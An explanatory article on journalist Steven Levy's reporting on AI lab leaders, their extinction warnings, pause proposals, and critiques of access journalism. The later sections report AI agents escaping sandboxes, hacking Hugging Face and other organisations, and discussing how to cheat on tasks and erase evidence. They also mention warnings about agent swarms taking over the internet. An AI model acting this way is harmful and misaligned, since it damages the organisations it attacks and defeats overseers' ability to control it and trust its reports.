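# Steven Levy on AI company leaders' safety claims and talk of existential risk

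## Steven Levy's reporting and the public warnings about AI

Steven Levy (born 1951) is an American journalist who has written about the computer industry since the early 1980s. He is editor at large of the technology magazine WIRED. Over the past decade, his subjects have included the founders and chief executives of OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the companies that build the most capable AI models. Several of these leaders have publicly warned that the technology they sell could end in human extinction. Levy tends to think they mean what they say, though many people who have read the same statements disagree.

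Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that can match or exceed people at any cognitive task. In this debate, existential risk is the risk that AI causes human extinction or a permanent loss of human control over the future. Such a loss of control would count as an existential catastrophe even if people went on living comfortably.

### From hackers to AI labs

Levy began writing about computers by accident. In Riptide's *Steven Levy*, an interview for an oral history of journalism and digital technology, he recalled earning a master's degree in literature, writing for Philadelphia's alternative newspaper at $10 a story, and planning to become a rock critic. Around the end of 1981, an editor at Jane Fonda's film company wanted a magazine article about computer hackers, which the company would option in advance for a film. Levy had never touched a computer, but he took the job,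 and *Rolling Stone* published the article in 1982.

Hackers had a reputation at the time as oddballs and addicts. Levy went to California and decided they were explorers, with something of the 1960s protest politics he had known at college. In his 1984 book *Hackers*, he described a "hacker ethic", which included the belief that information should be free. He says everything he has written since is a sequel to that book.

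Levy joined *Newsweek* in the mid-1990s and was its chief technology writer and a senior editor for about a dozen years. He was an early advocate of the internet and told newspaper executives that 100 million people would use it, while privately thinking that was a lot of people. He later told Riptide that nobody had managed to exaggerate the internet enough. The experience may have made him more willing to take very large claims seriously, though the internet exceeding its hype is weak evidence that another technology will.

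After *Newsweek*, Levy went to WIRED and wrote books that depended on companies giving him access. For *In the Plex* (2011), he spent two years observing Google with its management's full cooperation, according to Carnegie Council's *Steven Levy*. In 2014 he founded Backchannel, a technology publication on the blogging platform Medium. Condé Nast, which owns WIRED, bought Backchannel in 2016, and Levy returned with it. His book *Facebook: The Inside Story* appeared in 2020.

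Levy's profile of OpenAI was the cover story of WIRED's October 2023 issue, on sale that September, according to C_NCENTRATE's *North Star Interview*, in which he discussed it. He profiled Anthropic in 2025. That May he told the *Columbia Journalism Review* (CJR) that he had sat in on meetings at the company and interviewed its chief executive, Dario Amodei, several times. In March 2026 he appeared on New York public radio, in WNYC's *The Anthropic-Pentagon Standoff*, to discuss the company's dispute with the US government over military uses of its model Claude. What follows draws on what Levy has said in interviews, not on the text of the two profiles.

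### Musk and Altman in 2015

Levy was running Backchannel when OpenAI launched on 11 December 2015 as a non-profit co-chaired by Elon Musk of Tesla and Sam Altman of the start-up investor Y Combinator. OpenAI (2015) announced that donors had committed $1 billion, that it would strongly encourage its researchers to publish, and that it would share any patents with the world. Musk had suggested the $1 billion figure because he worried that a smaller one would sound "hopeless", and he had promised to cover whatever others did not give. OpenAI (2024) later said the non-profit had raised less than $45 million from Musk and more than $90 million from other donors.

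Levy interviewed OpenAI's co-chairs, Musk and Altman, about its launch. Within a week, the blogger Scott Alexander quoted several of the exchanges in *Should AI Be Open?* (2015). Musk said that one school of thought favoured many AIs and another a small number, and that "probably many is good". Altman wanted to avoid a single entity "a million times more powerful than any human". He contrasted OpenAI with Google, which has shareholders to enrich. When Levy asked whether OpenAI's systems could surpass human intelligence, Altman said he expected so, but that anything the group developed would be available to everyone.

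Levy then asked, "If I'm Dr. Evil and I use it, won't you be empowering me?" Musk called this an excellent question that they had debated. Altman replied that just as most people are good and together contain the few who are not, many AIs would stop the occasional bad actor. If there were only one AI, vastly stronger than anything else, he said, nothing could counteract it if it went wrong or Dr. Evil got hold of it. This balance-of-power argument works only if the many AIs are roughly equal and their owners can control them.

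Alexander doubted both conditions. He thought Dr. Evil was the wrong villain to worry about, because anyone having usable control over the first superintelligence would be a better outcome than he expected. He worried instead about a race between Dr. Good, who tests her AI until she is confident it is safe, and Dr. Amoral, who wants to finish first. Skipping the tests is faster, so Dr. Amoral would win if the two were otherwise equal. The hope had always been that the best researchers would join Dr. Good and give her an advantage. If she publishes her results, she loses that advantage, because Dr. Amoral can download them and switch on the AI while she is still testing.

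How much this matters depends on how AI develops. Alexander feared a "hard takeoff", in which AI goes from well below human ability to far above it in about a month, leaving no period when many similar AIs could check one another. His main evidence was evolution, which took some twenty million years to get from horned cows to hominids with spears and only tens of thousands more to get to nuclear weapons. He also expected powerful AI to be hard to control, because programs follow their instructions, which often differ from what the programmers meant, and a system stronger than its makers might not let them patch it.

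Alexander granted that OpenAI's plan makes the most sense if AI improves slowly and stays manageable. But he argued that the danger it guards against is mild in that case. His example was Microsoft, which once looked set to take over the internet before Apple and Google overtook it. Alexander treated concentrated power lightly, saying he could live with Google's Larry Page running the world if it came to that. Readers who fear a dictator with AI more than he did will find the essay less convincing.

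The essay did reach OpenAI's founders. On 2 January 2016 somebody emailed it to Musk, who forwarded it to Altman and two colleagues. Their replies are in *OpenAI Email Archives*, a compilation of messages that mostly became public through Musk's later lawsuit against Altman. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's research director, wrote that as they got closer to building AI it would make sense "to start being less open", and that it was "totally OK to not share the science". He added that sharing everything was still the right strategy for the time being, for recruitment. Musk replied "Yup" five minutes later. OpenAI itself published this exchange in 2024 as evidence that Musk had never understood the mission to mean giving AGI away.

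Even before the launch, on 20 November 2015, Altman told Musk that the bylaws would require the board's consent before the release of any technology that might compromise humanity's safety. That is hard to reconcile with what he told Levy three weeks later. Alexander marked cuts in the interview, so Altman may have qualified the promise in a passage Alexander left out. The wording of the launch text also varies. A day after the announcement, MIT Technology Review's *A Billion-Dollar Effort to Make a Kinder AI* (2015) quoted the founders as wanting AI spread as broadly and evenly "as is possible safely"; the version now on OpenAI's website lacks the word "safely", as does Alexander's quotation. Still, in the exchanges that Alexander quoted, Levy asked the right question and got a simpler, more generous answer than the founders were giving each other.

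The dispute over openness has continued even as people in it have changed their positions. Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, described a July 2026 letter defending models whose weights (the numbers a model learns in training) anyone can download. Microsoft organised the letter and 235 companies signed it, with OpenAI among the later ones. The signatories argued, among other things, that closed models are not inherently safe either.

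### The pause letter

In 2015, the argument over AI's dangers was a dispute among specialists. *Why Elon Musk and Reid Hoffman are Funding Smart Machines* (Lashinsky, 2015) called AI a divisive issue in "Nerdland" and added it to a long list of worries, though an entertaining one. OpenAI's release of ChatGPT in November 2022 brought the argument to a much larger public.

Four months later, the Future of Life Institute published *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter dated 22 March. The institute, a non-profit that campaigns on large-scale risks from technology, had also republished Alexander's essay in 2015. The signatories called on all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. They wanted the pause to be public and verifiable and to cover every key developer, and they wanted governments to impose a moratorium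 if the labs would not agree quickly. During the pause, labs and independent experts would write shared safety protocols, which outside auditors would check. Work on existing systems could continue. The signatories quoted OpenAI's own statement that independent review before training future systems might be important "at some point", and replied, "That point is now."

Institute staff wrote the open letter in consultation with AI researchers including Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, who both signed it, according to the Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023). Musk, who had left OpenAI's board in 2018, and Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak also signed. Kahn (2023), in *Elon Musk and Apple cofounder Steve Wozniak among over 1,100 who sign*, listed the heads of two smaller AI companies, Stability AI and Conjecture, among the signatories, but no leader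 of OpenAI, Google or Anthropic. An Anthropic spokesperson told Kahn that it was helpful for people to debate approaches to safety, without committing the company to anything. The institute's website now shows 31,810 signatures. A few early signatures were fake.

Kahn pointed out that the letter didn't define a model's "power" or include a method of verification. The institute answered that the total computation used in a training run is a good proxy for power, so a pause could apply above some threshold. Andrew Ng, a deep learning researcher who runs an AI company, called the moratorium "a terrible idea" and said only governments could enforce it. Other critics objected to the premise. The Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan thought the letter fed hype about AI and would probably help the companies it was supposed to restrain.

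No lab paused. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, told Albergotti (2023), in *Author of 'pause AI' letter reflects on its impact*, that he had never expected an immediate pause and had mainly wanted to make it respectable to ask for one. This account is a little convenient, because the institute's FAQ, nine days after the letter's date, had described a pause by the racing companies as "the central hope", though Tegmark may have hoped for a pause without expecting one. He could also point to Senate hearings and to polls in which most Americans favoured slowing down. It is hard to tell how much the letter contributed to these, because millions of people were trying ChatGPT in the same months.

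In 2026 the demand for a pause came back, unexpectedly from an AI company. On 4 June Anthropic published a report on AI systems that could design and train their own successors, perhaps within two years, and asked the major labs to slow down or temporarily pause. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) noted that the company had reportedly filed for a stock market listing days earlier. The Internet Governance Project's *Anthropic Tries to Revive the AI Pause* (2026) criticized the request as a repeat of the 2023 letter with more rational-sounding arguments. Later that year, 1,224 employees of leading labs signed a letter asking for the ability to pace AI development. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier* reported that OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed it.

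### The extinction statement

The lab leaders who had not signed the pause letter did sign the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* ten weeks later. The San Francisco non-profit released the statement, a single sentence of 22 words, on 30 May 2023. It says that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories include Altman, Amodei, Russell and Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind. Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, two of the most cited computer scientists alive, also signed. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) noted the conspicuous absence of Meta's leadership.

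The sentence contains no request for any particular action, as Dan Hendrycks, the center's director, intended. That June, CJR reported that he did not want "a very large menu of 30 potential interventions", which would have diluted the message, and that the signatories did not necessarily agree on what the threat would look like or how to stop it. He achieved both of his stated aims, which were to make the worst risks easier to talk about and to show how many experts took them seriously.

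But the statement's brevity also made it easy to sign. A lab head who signed the pause letter would have had to halt a training run or look like a hypocrite. Altman, Amodei and Hassabis could sign the extinction statement without stopping work on their next models, and their companies did keep building. Their signatures therefore show that they were willing to be seen taking extinction seriously, but are weak evidence of what they would give up to prevent it.

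Sara Goudarzi (2023), writing in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* on the day of the release, asked why anyone would keep improving a technology they feared so much. She wrote that AI is not a tsunami and that people who are that worried could slow it down. The linguist Emily Bender thought the "AI bros" were shouting about a monster to distract from data theft, energy use and bias. The *Bulletin*'s editor, John Mecklin, was less critical, and told CJR that the warnings would be useful if they got governments to start managing AI. Levy's cover story on OpenAI went on sale less than four months after Altman signed, and Levy had spent part of that year with Altman.

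## What Levy says about lab leaders' motives and the risk of extinction

When the cover story came out, an interviewer for the newsletter C_NCENTRATE asked Levy whether Altman was an oracle, a less macho sort of Silicon Valley "bro", or a smart man who knew he was opening Pandora's box. Levy didn't pick one, but said Altman had settled early in life on a vision of technology making the future better and pursued it with "single-minded commitment". He added that Altman was mature enough to sit through things that bored him, "all for the mission".

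### Mission and advantage

The interviewer then asked whether Altman's 2023 tour to meet world leaders had achieved anything real for OpenAI. Levy thought it had been very useful. It helped the company "cement status as the white hot center of the AI boom", and Altman met hundreds of developers who might build products on OpenAI's models. Press coverage was mostly positive and the leaders were respectful. Governments were still working out what to do about AI, and Levy thought this was why it was so valuable for Altman to put his case to them.

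So Levy saw Altman as a believer who was also good at promoting his company. These fit together, because someone who thinks OpenAI should be the one to build AGI will want it to have customers, money and friendly governments. The tour helped both the mission and the business, so it is poor evidence of which Altman cares about more.

Levy was similarly generous to OpenAI's staff. When the interviewer suggested that developers might just want to push boundaries without thinking first, Levy replied that they did think about consequences, though the idea of superintelligence "gets their blood hot". He said they believed they could build it safely and were working hard to do so. The company had known since GPT-2, an early language model, that it might be unwise to simply release its work, he said, and each new model got more testing. OpenAI also counted on finding weaknesses by letting many people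 use its models. "But of course there are no guarantees," Levy said. Learning from users works for mistakes that people survive, so it is a poor way to deal with the risk of extinction.

The labs' history gives some support to Levy's view that the concern is real. Sebastian Mallaby, Hassabis's biographer, told the writer Yascha Mounk that two of DeepMind's founders met at a safety lecture. Musk and Altman then talked about making OpenAI safer than DeepMind, and the group that left to start Anthropic thought OpenAI wasn't safe enough. Mallaby called it "a competitive safety thing". These people were worried about safety before they had much to sell, but each attempt to be the safer lab also added another competitor.

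### The paradox

Right after defending the staff in the interview, Levy said the "paradox" is that some people at OpenAI and other AI companies see a "non-trivial chance that AGI wipes us out" but have "decided unilaterally" that the risk is worth taking. He did not name them or say that Altman was one of them.

These two beliefs are compatible. A person can think a gamble might end in disaster and still take it, because the prize is large enough or because somebody else will take it anyway. The word "unilaterally" makes the remark a criticism, since very few of the people exposed to the risk have agreed to it. In September 2026, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic (research on making AI systems do what people intend), put the chance that AI kills everyone within the next decade at more than 10%. With about eight billion people alive, a 10% chance of losing all of them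 is equivalent, on average, to 800 million deaths.

The builders' sincerity doesn't excuse them, just as a surgeon who honestly believes a dangerous operation is worthwhile still needs the patient's consent. If anything, sincerity makes their position worse, because someone who sees a 10% chance of extinction and carries on is knowingly imposing that risk on others, while someone who sees no danger is at most mistaken or careless. Levy didn't take the argument that far. He described the decision without saying whether the builders were entitled to make it.

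An interviewer asked Levy at what point people should start demanding specifics about AGI from Altman. Levy said he had tried to push Altman and had printed his answers, which were "vague by his own admission". He added that people have struggled for decades with technologies that might have horrible consequences, and that ChatGPT had made that a mainstream conversation. He said it was "up to all of us" to decide whether the balance of risk and reward called for "drastic attempts to bottle up AI technology" or for regulation that strikes a "super tricky balance between constraint and innovation".

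Levy seems to have favoured regulation, since he called the alternative "drastic", a word people don't usually use for the option they prefer. He proposed no particular rules. He also didn't resolve how the public can weigh risk against reward very well when the man running the project is vague about what he is building and how he will know when he has it.

Levy has made no known comment on the pause letter or the extinction statement outside WIRED. He preferred regulation in September 2023, but that is consistent with signing either document or neither, so it isn't evidence of his view of them.

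### Important and dangerous

In May 2025, CJR's interviewer told Levy that some journalists worried about hyping AI by repeating what executives say. "I actually don't think that AI is overhyped," Levy answered. He said this didn't make everything about AI good, and that there were "real dangers and worries". But he said he didn't need Anthropic's publicists to tell him that large language models were a big deal, because anyone could see that by using them, and computers couldn't do such things a few years earlier.

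Using Claude for an afternoon will show somebody what it can do, which is good evidence that AI matters. It is very little evidence about extinction, because it doesn't show whether a much more capable successor would stay under human control. Levy gave no probability of extinction of his own in these two interviews. When he spoke of a "non-trivial chance", he was reporting what some builders think.

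He also would not say when AGI would arrive. He noted that people were predicting it in two, five or ten years, and said that even twenty would be "a flash" and forty would "still be huge". He acknowledged the argument over whether it will happen at all, but expected the world forty years on to be less recognisable to people today than 2025 would have been to people in 1985. On this view AGI's importance hardly depends on when it arrives, though the date matters a great deal for what people should do about it this year.

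Levy was interested in AI long before the current AI companies existed. According to the programme notes of Keen On America, an interview podcast, world-class engineers have told him that they went into AI after reading his 1992 book *Artificial Life*. This background may make him more willing than most reporters to believe that AI is momentous, but it hasn't made him gloomy. In *Appearances*, a list of talks on his website, Levy recalled telling Temple University's graduates in 2025 that AI had not ended their careers before they began.

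### Warnings that serve the industry

Many critics think the leaders' beliefs matter much less than how they benefit from their warnings. Lazar, Howard and Narayanan (2023) made this case in *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?*, published the day the extinction statement came out. They argued that the greatest dangers from technology have historically come from people who used it to accumulate wealth and power, and that a "rogue human" with AI's help is likely to do whatever harm a rogue AI might do, but much earlier. They were wary of people who want to "profit from bringing the people fire, and be trusted as the firefighters". In their view, the industry leaders who signed the statement were best placed to accumulate such power, and the regulations those leaders wanted against rogue AI would cement it.

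This argument holds even if every signatory was sincere, so Levy's good opinion of Altman's motives does not refute it. Levy's account of the world tour supports the critics. If governments did not know what to do about AI, and Altman toured the world presenting his view to respectful leaders, then he had influence that other people with views on AI lacked.

When extinction returned to the headlines in September 2026, other writers described more specific benefits to the companies. The philosopher LaBossiere (2026), in *Will AI Kill Us All?*, argued that frightened governments might impose regulations that well-funded AI companies could meet but new competitors could not. Lennard (2026), in *Tech CEOs' Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, argued that presenting a choice between apocalypse and redemption draws attention away from data centres and AI weapons while executives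 get rich. Serazio (2026), in *AI might "kill us all." That's still a savvy sales pitch*, argued that the warnings also advertise how powerful the product is.

Ball, in *We're all going to die, but not from AI* (2026), challenged the leaders' authority. He thought journalists had barely examined where these claims come from and had assumed that the people making the technology must know best. In Ball's account, the industry has drawn on a long history of stories about intelligent machines to promote a myth of super-smart men whose inventions the rest of us can't understand. He wrote that the men now seem to believe this myth, and to think their inventions must be terribly dangerous because only geniuses could have made them.

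Ball's version is the hardest for Levy to answer because it can explain sincere belief. Levy found that people inside OpenAI believed in superintelligence and took its dangers seriously, which is what Ball would expect a visitor to find. If Ball is right, their sincerity shows that the story had spread through the company, but is little evidence of whether it was true.

But explaining why people believe something doesn't show that they are wrong. Ball himself brought up Geoffrey Hinton, who left Google in 2023 to speak more freely about AI's dangers and called Hubinger's figure "not unreasonable" on British television. Hinton had no lab to promote by then. The sales-pitch theory also doesn't easily explain Hubinger, who said much the same in a 2022 talk, before Anthropic had Claude to sell.

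The critics also disagree about the companies' motives. In *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay* (2026), Newport wrote that the companies were acting "outside market interest", probably under the influence of an anti-humanistic ideology. He welcomed a call for a boycott and suggested that Congress might act next. Newport is much angrier with the companies than Levy is, but they agree that money doesn't fully explain the companies' behavior.

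### Should believers stop?

Other critics take the warnings at face value and ask why the work continues. *If You Think Your Product Could Wipe Out Humanity, It Shouldn't Exist*, the title of a Current Affairs article, is a fair summary of their position. In 2023, Lazar and colleagues wrote that if the signatories thought existing systems or their immediate successors might kill everyone, industry leaders should shut their data centres at once and hand everything over to national governments. They assumed that most signatories instead expected runaway AI to need a scientific advance that was still some way off.

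That assumption gave the leaders a way out, but it was mostly gone by September 2026. On September 8, Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher who had trained models at OpenAI and Anthropic for three years, resigned from Anthropic in a post on X. He wrote that both companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives", and that the people building AI earnestly believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Olson (2026) reports in *Anthropic's AI apocalypse warning is much too weak* that Amodei said in television interviews that he agreed with Coxon's views.

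Olson, a Bloomberg columnist, replied that if Amodei truly agreed, he would halt his most advanced research, especially on AI agents that can create their own successors. Researchers say they can do this work in a "sandbox", a sealed test environment. Olson pointed out that OpenAI's agents had recently escaped from one and hacked Hugging Face, another AI company. She also cited two precedents for stopping. Leading biologists called a voluntary moratorium on certain gene-splicing experiments in 1974, and the United Arab Emirates has agreed not to enrich uranium.

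Olson didn't think a halt would ruin Anthropic either. She thought the company could do well by helping businesses, many of which want smaller, cheaper models and haven't worked out how to use the ones they have. This may be optimistic, because investors have paid for much more than an IT provider. But if she is right, greed explains less of why Amodei keeps going, which makes Levy's picture of people committed to a mission more convincing.

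The usual defence is that superintelligence is coming anyway, so careful people should get there first, and that a lab that stopped alone would hand the lead to somebody worse. This argument has some force when nobody can stop the other labs, but much less when rivals might agree to stop together. It also suits everyone who makes it, and every lab in Mallaby's history thought it was the careful one.

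Levy's paradox does not rebut the demand to stop, which is a moral claim. Some critics go further and infer from the continued work that the leaders can't really believe what they say. Levy's remark is a good reply to them, because people who think a risk is worth taking will go on taking it. Thompson (2026), in *AI Safety Is Having a Moment*, gave a less flattering explanation. He imagined an intelligent species of the distant future reading the labs' essays and open letters as researchers now read an AI agent's written reasoning. The species would see that humans kept writing that they shouldn't do this while they kept doing it, and would conclude that they were delusional and "poisoned by the conviction that they had no choice".

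### Flawed messengers

In *The AI safety vibe shift* (2026), the technology journalist Casey Newton granted that critics can reasonably accuse AI companies of marketing, shifting blame and seeking regulation that favours them. He understood why most people had written off existential risk as a fantasy, but he thought the warnings deserved to be taken seriously. Newton disclosed at the top of the column that his fiancé works at Anthropic.

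The best support for his position comes from evidence that doesn't depend on what anyone says about their own motives. Thompson reported that OpenAI's agents exchanged tens of thousands of messages around the Hugging Face attack, some about how to cheat on their tasks and erase the evidence. Anthropic's models had also broken out of their test environments and compromised at least three organisations. A company's interest in sounding alarming is a good reason to discount its forecasts, but a poor reason to discount a break-in at another company. These incidents show that AI companies can lose control of systems they have already built, though they don't establish a 10% chance of extinction.

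Newton and Levy both treat the companies as interested parties who may still be right. Newton was more openly worried, and thought it fortunate that some members of Congress seemed ready to acknowledge the risks. Levy, speaking three years earlier, had left the weighing to "all of us".

### Conduct as evidence

If the leaders' interests and stated beliefs usually lead to the same actions, the useful evidence comes from cases where the two conflict, such as Coxon's resignation. He had moved from OpenAI to Anthropic because of Anthropic's reputation for safety, then left that job too. Since he was quitting, he had no product to sell. That makes him a better witness than Amodei to what people inside the labs believe, though his job didn't make him an authority on whether they are right.

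Hubinger wrote in response that Coxon was correct, that Anthropic was trying its best, and that it had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and was "not clearly on track" to get one. The two men agreed about the danger, but Coxon left and Hubinger stayed, so staying at a lab doesn't prove that someone disbelieves the warnings.

Amodei responded days later with an essay calling for labs and governments to cooperate in slowing the most advanced research. He warned that within six to twelve months, a swarm of agents like the one that attacked Hugging Face could be capable of taking over the entire internet. Franzen (2026), in *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all*, noted that Amodei also wanted more outside observers. Much like Lazar and colleagues, Franzen was less worried about extinction than about "some humans using AI to oppress, hurt and kill" others. Olson found Amodei's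 essay vague, apart from a proposal to place external auditors inside Anthropic and its rivals.

This essay is consistent with every reading of lab leaders' motives. A sincere leader afraid of losing a race would ask everyone to slow down together, and so would a company hoping for rules that only rich companies can follow. The proposal would be better evidence of motive if auditors could publish their findings and the company then acted on them to its own disadvantage. Anthropic has taken a step in that direction by hiring METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, to investigate its break-ins.

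OpenAI has done slightly more than talk. *OpenAI's Two-Week Pause* (2026), a New York Times podcast episode from August, presented the pause as the first known case of a major lab voluntarily slowing down. In September, Altman agreed with Amodei on the need to slow down and said that OpenAI would not go public that year. Two weeks is not long, and companies put off stock market listings for many reasons. Still, even a short pause requires a company to give something up, which signing the extinction statement did not.

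Other conduct suggests a competitive motive. Olson reported that in the past year both OpenAI and Anthropic had, for competitive reasons, obscured details of how their models process information, which made the models harder to monitor. In this case the companies put commercial advantage ahead of safety. This does not show indifference to danger, because a lab can hide such details from rivals and still monitor its own models. But it is hard to reconcile with asking outsiders for more oversight.

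Anthropic also included its warnings in the documents for its stock market listing. October 2026 headlines on *Dario Amodei*, Fortune's page of stories about him, report that the company lists the end of humanity among its risk factors and that its seven co-founders are splitting $200 billion almost evenly. Companies list risks partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, so the listed risk is weak evidence of fear. The co-founders would have to order any long halt, and the $200 billion gives a sense of how much it might cost them.

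Thompson wrote that, judging by their words, AI's leaders are begging the world to force them to brake. In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a bill that would do so by banning the development of superintelligence and temporarily pausing work on advanced AI. Unlike an audit requirement, a ban would affect the richest labs most, so it would be difficult to accuse a lab leader who lobbied for it of keeping out competitors. A leader who lobbied against it might still be sincere about the danger, but would be making the decision Levy described in 2023, this time with an alternative available.

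## Whether reporting by invitation trusts AI companies too much

Levy formed his opinions of the lab leaders largely by spending time with them, which he could do only because their companies agreed to it. The worry about this kind of reporting is that a company will open its meetings, staff and executives to a journalist it expects to treat it kindly, and that its expectation will usually be correct.

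### What each side gets

Levy told CJR that in 1984 he phoned Microsoft, said he was coming, and talked to Steve Ballmer and Bill Gates with no publicist in the room. These days even a four-person start-up might have a PR company that wants to sit in. Some executives hardly bother with reporters. Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's founder, has not given Levy an interview since Levy's book about the company came out, and Levy thinks Zuckerberg can get his message across through podcasters who won't press him.

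AI companies were still letting reporters in. Levy said this was because they are "involved in something pretty scary", so it is in their interest to let a journalist in, "somewhat". Anthropic got a profile from a well-known writer with a reputation for fairness, and Levy got meetings, interviews and details he wouldn't have known to ask about. He hadn't expected Claude to become a theme of the story, but it came up repeatedly in the meetings he attended.

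The company can also choose when to give reporters access. Newton wrote in Platformer that OpenAI had offered him an on-the-record dinner with Altman just after the launch of GPT-5, when users were angry that the company had removed older models. A reporter at such a dinner can still ask hard questions.

### The objection

CJR's interviewer told Levy that some journalists think any coverage that isn't explicitly critical, or doesn't expose wrongdoing, ends up promoting the company's narrative. This can happen without anyone being dishonest. A reporter who hopes for another invitation has a reason to be gentle, and one who spends weeks among clever, friendly people may start to share their views.

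Karl Bode made a much angrier version of the argument in his 2026 piece *Whoops, The Tech Press Mythologized Another Unethical Asshole*. He doesn't mention Levy. He attacks what he calls "CEO said a thing!" journalism, which repeats executives' claims without context, correction or expert analysis. He thinks it made Altman look like a sage and gave him cover when OpenAI's board tried to remove him in 2023. Bode also calls the danger of rogue AI a false threat, but that doesn't follow from anything he says about Altman's character, since a dishonest person can still sell something dangerous.

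The complaint fits some interviews better than others. The Spectator's *Why do journalists go easy on Sam Altman?* criticised the *Financial Times* editor's interview with Altman over lunch at his farm in May 2025. She described him chopping garlic and repeated his account of the race to AGI without much scepticism. She disclosed her paper's licensing deal with OpenAI but did not mention the lawsuits against the company.

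*How Tech Journalists Are Fueling the AI Hype Machine*, Loewinger's 2024 radio report for *On the Media*, collected claims that reporters could have checked. News programmes repeated the claim that GPT-4 had scored in the top 10% on the bar exam. Julia Angwin, the founder of Proof News, said that OpenAI had compared it with a group containing many people who had failed before, and that an MIT researcher's recalculation therefore put it at the 48th percentile. Reporters also wrote about Devin, an AI software engineer, based on its maker's videos. A programmer repeated one of the tasks in 36 minutes, while the timestamps in the video showed Devin taking more than six hours.

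Angwin said that after she published her doubts, a WIRED reporter, whom she did not name, wrote a rebuttal arguing that better systems would prove her wrong. She answered that journalists should assess the present and the recent past. AI agents have since improved enormously, so the reporter's forecast was good, but it was not a reason to believe the Devin video. Few outsiders could use Devin, so the problem was not too much access, and Angwin thought reporters should have asked to try it themselves.

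Max Read, a technology critic, focused more on who gains from such forecasts. In CJR's *Q&A* (2025), he argued that AGI has no accepted, measurable definition and that journalists who announce its arrival help AI companies raise money. At the time, OpenAI's contract with Microsoft allowed OpenAI to end the relationship once its board declared that the company had achieved AGI, so the term had financial significance. Read's examples were mainly columnists at *The New York Times*. Levy also uses the term, but he refuses to say when AGI will arrive, which does little to help companies raise money.

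### Levy's defence

Levy replied that he doesn't go into a company like Anthropic "to trash them". If he gets access, he gives the company a fair hearing and is open with it about where his article is going. He also talks to outsiders and critics. He said the point is to show who these people are and how they work, not to write "a giant editorial attacking the sector". Critics can cite what the company told him, and readers on any side can use the article to support their own argument.

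His example was a 2024 article about Microsoft's recovery. It was mostly a success story, but he also asked for interviews about conduct that regulators were examining, which Microsoft wouldn't have chosen to include. The European Union was investigating the company's anticompetitive behaviour towards Slack, a maker of workplace messaging software, and the US Federal Trade Commission was reviewing other conduct. Levy thought the balance gave "the whole package credibility". That is probably true, but Microsoft also stood to benefit from that credibility, because readers are more likely to believe praise when it comes with some criticism.

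The argument that this reporting leaves a record is better. Altman's reply to the Dr. Evil question became useful once people could compare it with the founders' emails, and it would have been just as useful if Levy had believed every word. But the emails took years to come out, so readers in 2015 had only the reply.

Levy's Facebook book offers a fuller test, because reviewers criticised him by name for how he used his access. Natasha Singer of *The New York Times* called the book "a tour de force of access journalism" but not of critical thinking, according to the extracts on Book Marks, a site that collects reviews. Penguin's website quotes the first half as praise. Singer thought Levy explained Facebook's data operations too briefly for readers to follow the investigations into them. In a *Book review* (2020) reprinted by the Bowling Green Daily News, Christina Passariello, *The Washington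 Post*'s technology editor, wrote that Levy asked tough questions but "seems at times too charmed by his access". She wrote that his seven interviews with Zuckerberg had produced little soul-searching.

Other reactions support Levy. The reviewer for Bloomberg Businessweek complained about company boilerplate, but also described Levy's findings. Levy had obtained much of Zuckerberg's 2006 notebook, which contained a plan for "Dark Profiles" of people who had never joined Facebook, and he confirmed that such profiles existed for a time. The subtitle of *A New Book Reveals Facebook's Problems Started Way Before the 2016 Election* (Godwin, 2020) calls even Levy's most generous conclusions "pretty damning". Critics of Facebook could use his book, as he says they should be able to.

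Levy was good at finding out what Facebook had done, but several reviewers thought he learned much less about why. This matters for his AI reporting because his most contested judgements there are about motives.

Facebook told Levy afterwards that he had done a fair job and that "no one will ever get this access again". This suggests he didn't go easy on the company. It also shows how fragile reporting by invitation is, since Facebook seems to have responded to a fair book by denying later reporters the same access.

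Levy has also faced a conflict of interest. He sits on the council of the Authors Guild, a writers' organisation that is suing OpenAI and Microsoft over the use of books to train AI. He abstained when the council voted on the suit because he writes about both companies. He still told CJR that authors should be paid, and called the outcome "a jump ball". Abstaining was sensible, but he remains part of a group that is suing companies he covers. His employer, Condé Nast, has a tie in the other direction because it has a deal with OpenAI over its publications' content. The deal didn't stop *The New Yorker*, another Condé Nast magazine, from publishing a very damaging investigation of Altman.

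### Altman before and after his dismissal

Levy spoke of Altman's "single-minded commitment" in September 2023. Two months later OpenAI's board fired Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid". He returned within days, under a mostly new board, after staff threatened to leave en masse.

Helen Toner, an AI policy expert and one of the four directors who removed Sam Altman, explained why in May 2024. She said he had for years withheld information, misrepresented what was happening at the company and in some cases lied outright (Hetzner, 2024, *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired*). The directors learned about ChatGPT's launch from Twitter. In October 2023 Toner co-published a paper that compared OpenAI's approach to safety unfavourably with Anthropic's, and she said Altman then lied to other directors to try to push her out.

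Toner's word alone would be weak evidence, because she had lost a power struggle with Altman, but reporters who spoke to many other insiders heard similar things. Slashdot's *Is the Altruistic OpenAI Gone?* summarised an extract from Karen Hao's book *Empire of AI*, for which she interviewed more than 90 current and former OpenAI employees. Shortly before the dismissal, Sutskever told three directors that he didn't think Altman should "have the finger on the button for AGI". The board had already found that Altman had not been forthcoming about several matters, including a breach of the company's safety review procedures.

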